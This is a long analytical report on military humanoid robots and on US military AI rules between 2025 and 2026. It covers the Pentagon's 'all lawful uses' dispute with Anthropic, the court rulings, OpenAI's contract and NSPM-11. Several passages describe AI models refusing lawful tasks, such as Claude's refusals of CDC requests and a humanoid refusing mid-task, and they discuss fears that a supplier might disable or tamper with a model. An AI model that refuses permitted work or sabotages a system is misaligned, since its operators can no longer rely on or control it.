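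The Stanford review's pages on war cover drones, uncrewed boats and ground vehicles but do not mention humanoids. They describe robots that resupply troops, clear mines, watch the enemy and carry weapons. The review concludes that researchers are still evaluating how well highly autonomous systems work in real operations, and it lists their reliability, cost, cybersecurity and accountability as open questions. The Wall Street Journal quotes these doubts in its story about the Phantom. They apply to humanoids too, but the review raised them about robots that armies already use. Developers of humanoids would have to resolve them and also show that legs are worth the added difficulty.

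### China's plans and purchases

China has the largest humanoid industry and the best-documented military interest outside the United States. Asharq Al-Awsat's *From Dance Floor to War* reports the findings of a Reuters review of more than 100 Chinese procurement notices, studies, patents and other records. In May 2025 the People's Liberation Army (PLA) invited bids to supply and install a humanoid and provide training. In September 2025 a notice linked to the National University of Defense Technology called for a system for humanoid perception and dexterous handling. Reuters couldn't establish whether anyone won either contract. In June 2026 the PLA budgeted about $300,000 for equipment to collect and label training data for humanoids.

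These sums are tiny for an army of that size, and they fit a research programme much better than preparations to field robots soon. The purchase of data equipment may be the most informative, because it suggests that the PLA has the same shortage of data that Stanford describes.

The most detailed plan appears in a study that researchers at the university published in August 2025. Six robots, which could be humanoids, robot dogs or uncrewed vehicles, join two assault teams and clear a building room by room with soldiers. The researchers expected the equipment to be available in five to ten years. The study doesn't specify the robots' weapons or what the robots should do when they meet civilians. A July 2025 article in the army's newspaper, PLA Daily, discussed how a robot might get permission to fire at a living target after a person had verified the target.

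In August 2026 the state-owned arms maker Norinco said its Fuxi humanoid could perform guard duty, patrols and reconnaissance, and could be operated remotely by a person. These are the company's own claims rather than results from a trial. An AI-generated montage from the PLA's Eastern Theater Command, which showed humanoids overwhelming Taiwan's defences, is at most evidence of ambition. Reuters found no evidence that any operational PLA unit had an armed humanoid.

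### Ukraine, India, South Korea and Russia

The only reported humanoid trial in a war zone took place in Ukraine, with American robots. 24 Канал describes a Ukrainian concept called Army of Robots, which would gradually hand the most dangerous physical work at the front to humanoid-like machines and combine them with sensors, drones and ground vehicles. Ukraine's actual experience so far is with cheaper robots on tracks and wheels.

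India's project is at the prototype stage, well before a trial with soldiers. Scientists at the Defence Research and Development Organisation, the country's military research agency, said in May 2025 that they were building a humanoid for dangerous tasks such as handling mines and explosives. They had made separate prototypes of the upper and lower body, tested them in the laboratory, and hoped to finish the robot by 2027.

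South Korea's shortage of recruits gives it a strong reason to want humanoids, but its army began by testing robot dogs for counter-terrorism and reconnaissance in 2024. Base Group's planned investment in Foundation is a business deal and doesn't show that the South Korean army wants the Phantom.

Russia's best-known military demonstration of a humanoid is still FEDOR's pistol shooting in 2017. A newer Russian humanoid, AIdol, fell over on stage at its launch in Moscow in November 2025. It is a civilian robot, and many good humanoids have fallen in public, so the fall is a poor measure of Russian military research. But after almost five years of full-scale war, there is no good public evidence that Russia has sent a humanoid to the front.

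### Rules, money and engineering

Safety restrictions do little to slow the current tests, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover unarmed robots or require a senior review of early prototypes. Most civilian rules also either exempt the military or have yet to be written for humanoids.

Some restrictions do have an effect. Some of the best makers, such as Boston Dynamics, refuse to arm their robots, which leaves the work to smaller companies like Foundation. In the American pilot, the Phantom handles weapons but doesn't fire them, though Pathak didn't say who set that limit. Foundation also buys some parts from China and is changing its suppliers because of the import limits. Each of these may delay Foundation by months, but none is the reason the MK-1 couldn't stand up after a fall.

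Reuters found no armed humanoids in China's operational units, even though the PLA isn't bound by Directive 3000.09 and Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. This suggests that American rules aren't the main obstacle to fielding them, although China has its own policy that people should control AI weapons, and it could have a secret programme. Wang Yonghua, a researcher at China's Academy of Military Sciences, blames unsolved problems in movement, perception and intelligence, as well as high manufacturing costs. American engineers cite much the same problems.

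At the end of 2026, engineering therefore limits military humanoids more than safety rules do, and money may limit Foundation even more. Removing every safety restriction wouldn't improve the Phantom's hands or pay the people who design them. It would mostly affect robots that don't exist yet, so governments have time to work out rules for armed humanoids before anyone can field many of them.

The simplest kind of armed humanoid, a remotely operated robot that fires a rifle, may arrive soon, and it needs no senior review. Pathak says the Phantom's next hands will have wrists that help it fire weapons. A version that chose its own targets would need the review. Pathak has already described emergencies in which he would want the robot to fire by itself.

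## The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of AI models, 2026

On 9 January 2026, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to stop accepting suppliers' limits on lawful military uses of AI. His memo (2026), an AI strategy for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave officials 180 days to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Once a supplier agrees to that term, its usage policy can't prohibit any lawful military use.

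The memo was one of three that Hegseth issued that day to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the memo, he called military AI a race and accepted that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". An AI model is aligned if it reliably does what people intend.

Some of his other instructions may matter more for robots. He told officials to give troops the newest AI models within 30 days of public release and to remove "blockers" in areas including test and evaluation. A Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly, can waive any requirement not set by statute.

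Thirty days is plenty of time to update a chatbot that summarises reports. But Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after such an update to an armed humanoid, and these could easily take longer than a month. The robot would have to run an older model unless somebody waived the tests. It's unclear whether the board could do so, because the directive is policy rather than statute but allows a waiver only for the senior review, not for testing.

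The board answers to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Michael also takes part in the senior review of autonomous weapons, and he led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Because his job is to remove barriers, he may be less sceptical of a new weapon than other reviewers would be.

Defense One (2026) slightly overstated Hegseth's position when it counted "responsible AI" and ethical considerations among the blockers he wanted to eliminate. In his memo's section on responsible AI, Hegseth attacks usage policies and what he calls ideological tuning, but he doesn't repeal the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles. However, he also ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, which could weaken those principles later.

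### The two limits Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed some uses forbidden to ordinary customers, such as offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits didn't seem to worry the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

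That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, an AI platform for the Pentagon's three million staff. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Michael and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded draft clauses from December to early March, in emails that the court found consistently respectful.

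Relations worsened after American forces used Claude, through the software contractor Palantir, in the operation to capture the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, a senior official says that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir about the raid in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters. Neither side disputed in court that Amodei had told the Pentagon, before it acted against Anthropic, that the company did not object to what appears to be the same operation.

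When Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a designation that lets the government exclude a supplier from its systems. Alternatively, he might force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct private companies' production for national defence. Amodei published his refusal on 26 February.

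The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the label and told every company that does business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence.

The paperwork came afterwards. Michael dated his four-page risk assessment 2 March, Hegseth signed the formal decision on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei a message about a new draft of the contract, saying they were "very close". Anthropic was the first American company to publicly receive such a label under the defence procurement law, according to The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting*.

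Hegseth had thus threatened to treat the company as both essential to national security and a danger to it. A supplier can be both, but forcing a company to keep supplying software makes little sense if the government really fears that the company will sabotage it.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials, rather than AI companies, should decide how the military uses AI. Voters can remove a president and Congress can refuse to fund a weapon, but nobody elected Amodei. If each supplier could attach its own moral limits, an army that bought AI from five companies would fight under five sets of rules, written by people who don't answer for lost battles or dead soldiers.

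The limits are also hard to apply. The official who spoke to Axios said both had a large grey area around them, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate each use separately. For example, a system that shoots down incoming drones while a sailor watches might or might not count as "fully autonomous". A commander with missiles on the way can't wait for a supplier's answer, but according to Michael's court declaration, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December that the Pentagon call them in real time to ask for an exception.

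A model might also refuse a lawful task at a moment when the refusal could get a soldier killed. A milder case occurred in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Anthropic helped to fix the problem, and the agency wasn't using the version built for national security.

The Pentagon says it doesn't intend to use Claude for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Even if that is true, it is fair to ask why the Pentagon wouldn't put the promise in a contract. Its best answer is probably that it can be unclear where such a ban begins, which could make officers hesitate over lawful uses they need.

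### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei wrote to the Pentagon that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake would do. Language models can learn mistaken judgments from their training data, and a mistake is more dangerous when nobody supervises the model. He based the limits on how Anthropic's models fail in tests, which the company knows better than most of its customers.

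Even very rare failures add up. A source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* asks whether a one-in-a-million chance of unpredictable behaviour is worth taking if the result could be catastrophic. If a weapon's AI model had that chance of a wrong shot each time it judged a target, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong shot in 100,000 judgments would be

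$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%.$$

A robot that reassesses each person it sees once a second would make about 100,000 judgments per person in 28 hours. Nobody has shown that a language model is anywhere near reliable enough to make that many judgments in a real house.

On surveillance, Anthropic argued that the law hadn't kept up with AI. An agency can lawfully hold many scattered facts about people, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of everybody's life. Following existing law therefore protects people less than it did when combining those facts took many clerks.

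Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. That offer is a good reply to the charge that he wanted a veto, because a customer who can leave doesn't have to accept the supplier's terms. But the Pentagon couldn't leave quickly, since Claude was the only AI model of its kind on the military's classified systems, and officials admitted that replacing it would be very disruptive.

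Amodei's reliability objection was also limited to what current AI can do safely, so a much better model could remove it. The Pentagon has its own testers, and once they had good evidence that a model was ready, Anthropic would need a different reason to refuse.

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic went to court twice because Hegseth had used two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in San Francisco heard the challenge to Trump's and Hegseth's posts and the case about 10 U.S.C. § 3252, which covers the Pentagon's national security systems. The second law, 41 U.S.C. § 4713, covers information technology purchases across the government, and challenges under it go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

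Lin suspended the first label and the orders in both posts on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the second label. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* points out that the appeals court wasn't reviewing Lin's ruling and hadn't yet decided whether the label was legal. The court only weighed Anthropic's financial losses against judges interfering with the Pentagon's AI supply during a war. The final rulings came in August and September.

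| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Is a bad motive needed? | Yes | No |
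| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Could Anthropic's chance to object come after the label? | No | Yes |
| Result | Label struck down | Label upheld |

Lin concluded that § 3252 is aimed at hidden attacks, and that a company which openly insists on a contract term isn't an adversary. Michael had warned in an assessment that Anthropic could switch off or alter Claude during an operation. By the summer the government no longer defended that claim, because nobody disputed that Anthropic can't reach Claude once it is on the Pentagon's systems. The government argued instead that the company might secretly tamper with a future version.

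The Pentagon had also skipped several steps. Its own rules require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one while he was negotiating with Anthropic. Nothing in the government's files showed that anyone had considered milder measures. The government's lawyers conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But Lin didn't order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

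In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. According to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks. The majority counted this as manipulating the product. It saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", as Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, but held that § 4713 depends on what a company does, regardless of its motives. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other law, so the two rulings are compatible on what the statutes mean.

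Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had called the label "a spectacular overreach" when the court heard the case in May, according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" should mean hostile manipulation because it comes at the end of a list of hostile acts. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* wrongly says she argued that Anthropic did fit the definition of a supply chain risk.

 

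National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* says that, under the majority's reading, a company could be a supply chain risk because of a feature as ordinary as being able to cut off its software when a customer doesn't pay. A defence secretary must still find in writing that excluding a supplier is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available, but the majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a clean break over checking each use of Claude. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe a different kind of threat.

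The disagreement about free speech is harder to explain away, because both courts looked at much the same events. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's argument that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI for years, and Amodei had published a long essay on the subject in January 2026, yet the Pentagon kept negotiating until he refused its term. Lin used the same history to reach the opposite conclusion. The two limits had existed for years without anyone calling them a security risk, and Hegseth threatened the label only after the quarrel became public.

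Anthropic's refusal and its public criticism both seem to have played a part. Their effects can't be separated by timing, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Michael's assessment is better evidence. He wrote that the risk grew when Anthropic insisted on its terms, and grew again when it became "increasingly hostile" in the press. Katsas's finding of no causal link is therefore hard to accept in full.

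The Pentagon needed to win only one of the two cases to forbid contractors from using Claude in defence work. It can also keep removing Claude from its own systems, but the September ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government opposed the request on 18 November. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but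 Henderson's dissent gives the other judges a ready argument for rehearing the case.

### What the other companies signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified systems within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. OpenAI (2026) listed three red lines: mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two closely resemble the limits that Anthropic had just lost its contract over. OpenAI also told the government that Anthropic shouldn't be labelled a supply chain risk, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI's Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*.

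OpenAI protects those lines differently. Its contract lets the Pentagon use its AI "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law and established safety and oversight rules. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the company relies heavily on technical control. Its models run only on cloud servers, never on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI also runs and updates the filters that check how people use the models.

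This gives OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had. Claude's military version has a monitor that can't intervene, and Anthropic can't see its results. If the Pentagon mainly feared that a supplier might block a lawful task, OpenAI's filters should have worried it more. The Pentagon may have trusted OpenAI more because it accepted the principle of "all lawful purposes". That would make the dispute more about who has the final say than about what the software can do.

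Critics doubt that OpenAI's contract forbids much. The blogger drew337494 points out in *Perfectly Transparent* that the contract refers to Directive 3000.09, which doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The cloud-only rule is probably the stronger protection, because an officer can't reinterpret it as easily as a clause about lawful use.

Elon Musk's xAI was the first of the other laboratories to accept "all lawful use" at any level of classification, a source told Axios. xAI was also the only leading AI laboratory to bid in its own right in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software. OpenAI took a limited part, offering to turn spoken commands into digital instructions but not to control drones, connect weapons or select targets. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes plans to put xAI's Grok model on classified and unclassified networks.

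Google, which had dropped its weapons pledge a year earlier, agreed later in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks. Far less is public about the limits in Google's and xAI's contracts than about those in OpenAI's. All three companies had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Pentagon's unclassified work, which carries less risk because most of it is closer to office tasks, such as making slides, than to choosing targets.

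### A humanoid run by a commercial model

None of these agreements was written for robots, and Foundation trains its own AI system for the Phantom. But an army that used a general-purpose model from OpenAI or Anthropic to plan a robot's actions would also take on that model's limits.

The contract would set some of those limits. Under Anthropic's terms, a humanoid run by Claude could probably carry ammunition, map a house and point out armed people to an operator, but it couldn't decide on its own to shoot them. Under "all lawful uses", the supplier would have no say in that decision.

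Some refusals would come from the model's training. A refusal can do more harm in a humanoid than in a chatbot, where it mostly annoys the user. If a robot refused while carrying one end of a stretcher upstairs, its balance software would keep it upright, but the soldier at the other end would be stuck. Engineers would have to decide in advance what the robot does after a refusal, for instance that it finishes carrying the patient before it stops. A refusal could also save someone if an order to shoot was unlawful or came from an enemy on the radio.

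Where the model runs matters most for OpenAI's customers. A humanoid's onboard computer is an edge device, so an OpenAI model could guide the robot only over a radio link, which an enemy can jam. But an army could combine models, using OpenAI's in the cloud to plan the search and another supplier's on the robot to choose targets. OpenAI's red line against directing autonomous weapons might cover that arrangement, but the company could enforce it only if it knew about the arrangement.

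The September ruling affects robot makers too. A company that built Claude into a humanoid for the Pentagon would have to replace Claude and test the robot again. It is less clear whether the ban applies if the company's engineers only used Claude to write the balance software. The ban covers use "as part of the performance" of a contract, and the National Law Review warns that nobody knows exactly how far that phrase extends.

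The majority's reasoning might even apply to a maker that trains its humanoid never to hold a gun, since that restricts what the product does. Section 4713 covers information technology, which would plausibly include the robot's software. Exclusion would do little harm to a company such as Figure, which promised not to sell to the military at all, but much more to one that sells unarmed robots to the Army and wants them to stay unarmed.

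### What "lawful" rules out

"All lawful uses" still excludes deliberate attacks on civilians and any use that breaks a statute, and a defence secretary can't change the Constitution or the law of war. But the Pentagon's lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and a supplier that can't see how the military uses its model has little chance to object.

Neither the law of war nor Directive 3000.09 expressly bans autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" could include even an armed humanoid that clears a house on its own, if it met the conditions of both.

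The defence secretary can also rewrite the directive, and in June 2026 Trump ordered Hegseth to update it. Suppose a humanoid's AI supplier has agreed to "all lawful uses", and Pentagon policy requires a person to approve every shot. If the secretary deletes that requirement, the robot may then fire without human approval, even though the supplier's contract hasn't changed. A contract that names a particular version of the policy would give more protection, but only as long as the supplier was willing to enforce it against its largest customer.

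A limit written into the contract itself can be changed only if both sides agree. That makes it a real safety restriction, and it is also why the Pentagon objects to it. Congress could address both sides' concerns by putting the limit in a statute. Elected representatives would then have made the rule, it would apply to every supplier, and "all lawful uses" would exclude anything it prohibited. But Congress is slow, and a statute written for today's unreliable models might still be in force when better ones could safely do more.

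## The United States rewrites its military AI rules, 2025 to December 2026

Once an AI supplier accepts "all lawful uses", the Pentagon's own rules determine most of what it may do with the supplier's models. Between early 2025 and December 2026, the Trump administration cut the number of staff who check weapons, sped up approvals for drones and anti-drone weapons, and ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. Several of these changes would affect a humanoid robot that carried a weapon or ran a commercial AI model, though none were aimed at humanoids.

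### Fewer people to check weapons

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 because it didn't trust the armed services to grade equipment they wanted to buy. The services run the trials, but the office approves the test plans for major weapons, watches the trials and reports the results to Congress.

On 28 May 2025 Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous staff, and ended its support contracts. He argued that some of its work was redundant and not required by law, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. The Pentagon's 2027 budget request would also cut the office's proposed funding by two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

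With half the staff, the office has to watch fewer trials or watch them less closely. Some of the lost work may well have been redundant, since a big weapons programme has several layers of testers, but not all of it was. The cut makes little difference to today's humanoids, because Foundation's research contracts are far too small to count as a major programme. It would matter if the Army ordered thousands of armed humanoids, because the Army would then do nearly all the checking of robots it wanted.

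The Pentagon also lost people who worked on protecting civilians. After an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021, seven of them children, the Biden administration put specialists in military headquarters to help planners work out who lived near a target and to look into reports of civilian deaths. In early 2025 the Pentagon moved to close both the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advised commanders, and the office responsible for this programme. The move fitted Hegseth's aim of making the forces more lethal, but it's unclear who was supposed to take over the work. Congress had established the centre by law, so Hegseth couldn't abolish it alone, though he could leave it with very few staff.

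These specialists didn't approve weapons, so losing them doesn't get robots to soldiers any faster. It does remove a protection for people who live near targets, and no comparable replacement is known.

### Small drones become consumables

In July 2025 Hegseth loosened the rules for small drones. The Pentagon had tracked them as durable equipment, much like aircraft, and units needed several approvals to fly them. The new policy treats drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kilograms) as consumables, like ammunition. Units can train with them immediately and may test non-lethal autonomous ones in controlled places, according to Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge*. Breaking Defense reported that Hegseth wanted every Army squad to have small attack drones by the end of September 2026 and let troops modify drones in the field.

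His reason was that America's enemies had a head start. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance", he wrote in the memo, which Soldier Systems reprinted.

Much of this cut waste, such as years of tracking for cheap drones that are built to explode. But Hegseth also told the armed services to "modify or delete" any policy that overregulates testing, training, buying or fielding, according to Military Times' *Hegseth calls for extensive reforms to Pentagon drone buying practices* (2025). An officer in a hurry could call almost any test overregulation, including one that prevents a drone from exploding while a soldier is holding it.

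The policy covers only aircraft and left Directive 3000.09 in place. The policy would be hard to extend to humanoids. The Phantom MK-1 weighs three times the policy's weight limit and costs $100,000 a year to lease, so an army is unlikely to treat it like ammunition soon.

### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Early in the war, an American strike hit a girls' school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab, killing an estimated 120 children. The military had labelled the school a military facility, reportedly because its data was out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

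Nobody has established how far AI contributed to the strike. Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, and the Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly used Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, but that a person makes the final decision.

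Palantir may be right, because old data can get people killed even without AI. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners relied on outdated maps. The stronger worry about AI is the pace of targeting it allows. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If carefully checking one target took two hours, checking them all that day would take 83 people working around the clock. Planners had probably checked many of the targets long before the war, but an old check doesn't help if the building has since become a school.

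If Amodei is right about the final decision, a human was in the loop and the children still died. Human approval protects civilians only if the person has the time and information to say no. The civilian harm specialists did work like rechecking who was near a target, though nobody has shown that they would have caught this mistake.

More AI might also have caught it. Several targeting experts hope software will compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any mismatch for a person to review, according to a Bloomberg story on the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, carried by NDTV.

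### A doctrine for AI that starts attacks

Senior officers approved that doctrine in April 2026, weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the Minab strike. The doctrine sets out how American forces choose targets and replaced an edition from September 2024. It describes current practice as human in the loop, but a chapter on the future forecasts a shift to AI that starts actions while people monitor it. The chapter cites the speed of future wars and enemies' progress in AI, which "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

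The doctrine also adds material on reducing civilian harm and warns officers against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-assisted decisions but doesn't provide any. A Joint Staff spokesperson said the revision process lasted several years, so it probably wasn't a response to the war.

The new edition doesn't change which weapons need approval. A humanoid sentry that could start its own attack on a person needed a senior review in both March and May 2026. But doctrine shapes what officers train for and what they ask companies to build. The Pentagon has not released the document, and the newest public edition dates from 2018.

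Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human operator in the loop, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out. A Pentagon official nevertheless told NOTUS that under the directive an operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That may describe what American forces do, but the Pentagon could end the practice without breaking the directive.

### What NSPM-11 replaced

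On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security. It rescinded President Biden's NSM-25 and the framework of rules that came with it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) blames NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and a dangerous dependence on single suppliers.

That dependence was real, since Claude had been the only model of its kind on the military's classified systems. But NSM-25 seems an odd thing to blame, because Biden had told officials to make it easier for new companies to compete. The dependence was also easing before Trump rescinded NSM-25. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies for its classified networks.

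| | NSM-25 and its framework (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Nine, which nobody could waive | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact uses | Risk assessment, realistic tests and operator training before use | No special category; all AI needs rigorous testing |
| Waivers | In writing, for up to a year, with published totals | Left to later policy |
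| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09 | Directive 3000.09 to be updated within 90 days |
| Suppliers | No comparable clause | Must not be able to disable or degrade AI that forces depend on |

The clearest loss is the ban on nine uses of AI. One part of it barred commanders from relying on poorly tested software to estimate how many civilians an air strike would endanger, while NSPM-11 has only a general testing requirement. Another part prohibited removing people from a president's decisions on nuclear weapons, and NSPM-11 has no such clause.

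*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, argues that agencies now get very little guidance on respecting people's rights when they use AI. It also objects that NSPM-11 refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections cover many non-citizens in the United States.

Some of the detail may come back. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems. He told them to keep it as close as appropriate to the rules for civilian agencies, which require risk assessments and tests for high-impact uses, but the word "appropriate" gives them a lot of discretion.

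### Testing and control under NSPM-11

NSPM-11 also requires AI for national security to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test it. Trump ordered a test range, subject to funding, and gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods. The memorandum defines a system as controllable if people can monitor it and correct it when necessary. A system with a human on the loop could meet that definition, so the memorandum doesn't require a person to approve each shot.

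The clause on suppliers makes military sense, because no army wants a robot that its maker, or a hacker with the maker's passwords, can switch off during a fight. But remote control by the maker can also be a safety feature. If a maker discovered that its latest update made humanoids fall when carrying a load downstairs, it could disable the update for civilian customers that night. For the Army's robots, it would first need the government's approval. If nobody at the Pentagon can approve an urgent fix overnight, soldiers will spend longer next to a robot that its maker knows is dangerous.

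Trump also told agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies. This applies to subcontractors too. Agency heads can allow exceptions for up to a year, but must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. Most readers took the clause as a response to Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on autonomous weapons and surveillance. The memorandum's policies also include reliability, so an agency could in principle use the clause against a company that kept supplying unsafe robots.

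Two experts disagreed in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* about how much had changed. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, saw more continuity than change, because Trump kept commanders responsible for how they use AI. He doubted whether people would trust this White House to apply the policy. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, thought the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as requirements to meet together. He pointed out that Biden had relied on a civilian standards body to test the most advanced models, and companies took part voluntarily, whereas Trump moved the testing into the national security agencies and made it a term of contracts.

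Bringing testing in-house could make it stricter, because a customer can refuse to buy a model that fails. But it also lets the agencies that are in a hurry to use AI decide whether it is ready. Together with the cuts to the operational testing office, this leaves fewer people with a reason to report problems.

### The update that has not appeared

The new version of Directive 3000.09 was due on 3 September 2026. By early December the Pentagon had not published it, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. The update may be late, or Hegseth may have issued it without publishing it. By law he must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of any change and explain his reasons, but the committees don't have to publish the notice.

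NSPM-11 says the update must lead to "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and must fit the memorandum's policies, which include both faster adoption and rigorous testing. Hegseth could meet those conditions with a stricter directive or a looser one. Horowitz expected an update anyway because the technology changes quickly, and thought it could at least make the directive easier for the public to understand.

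Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends clarifying the definitions instead of replacing them. Its best example concerns the "specific target group" that an operator may select for a semi-autonomous weapon. A brigade sends drones to attack a particular tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A humanoid sent after four particular gunmen would face the same problem if they split up and hid among the residents of a house. If the new text let the robot keep searching, it would choose whom to shoot but still count as semi-autonomous, with no senior review.

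According to the article, a weapon's category can also depend on how an army chooses to use it. Anduril's Altius drones can reportedly find and track targets by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. A humanoid could likewise have one setting that waits for approval and another that doesn't. A useful update would require testers to examine every setting, including those the Army promises not to use.

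### Faster approval for weapons against drones

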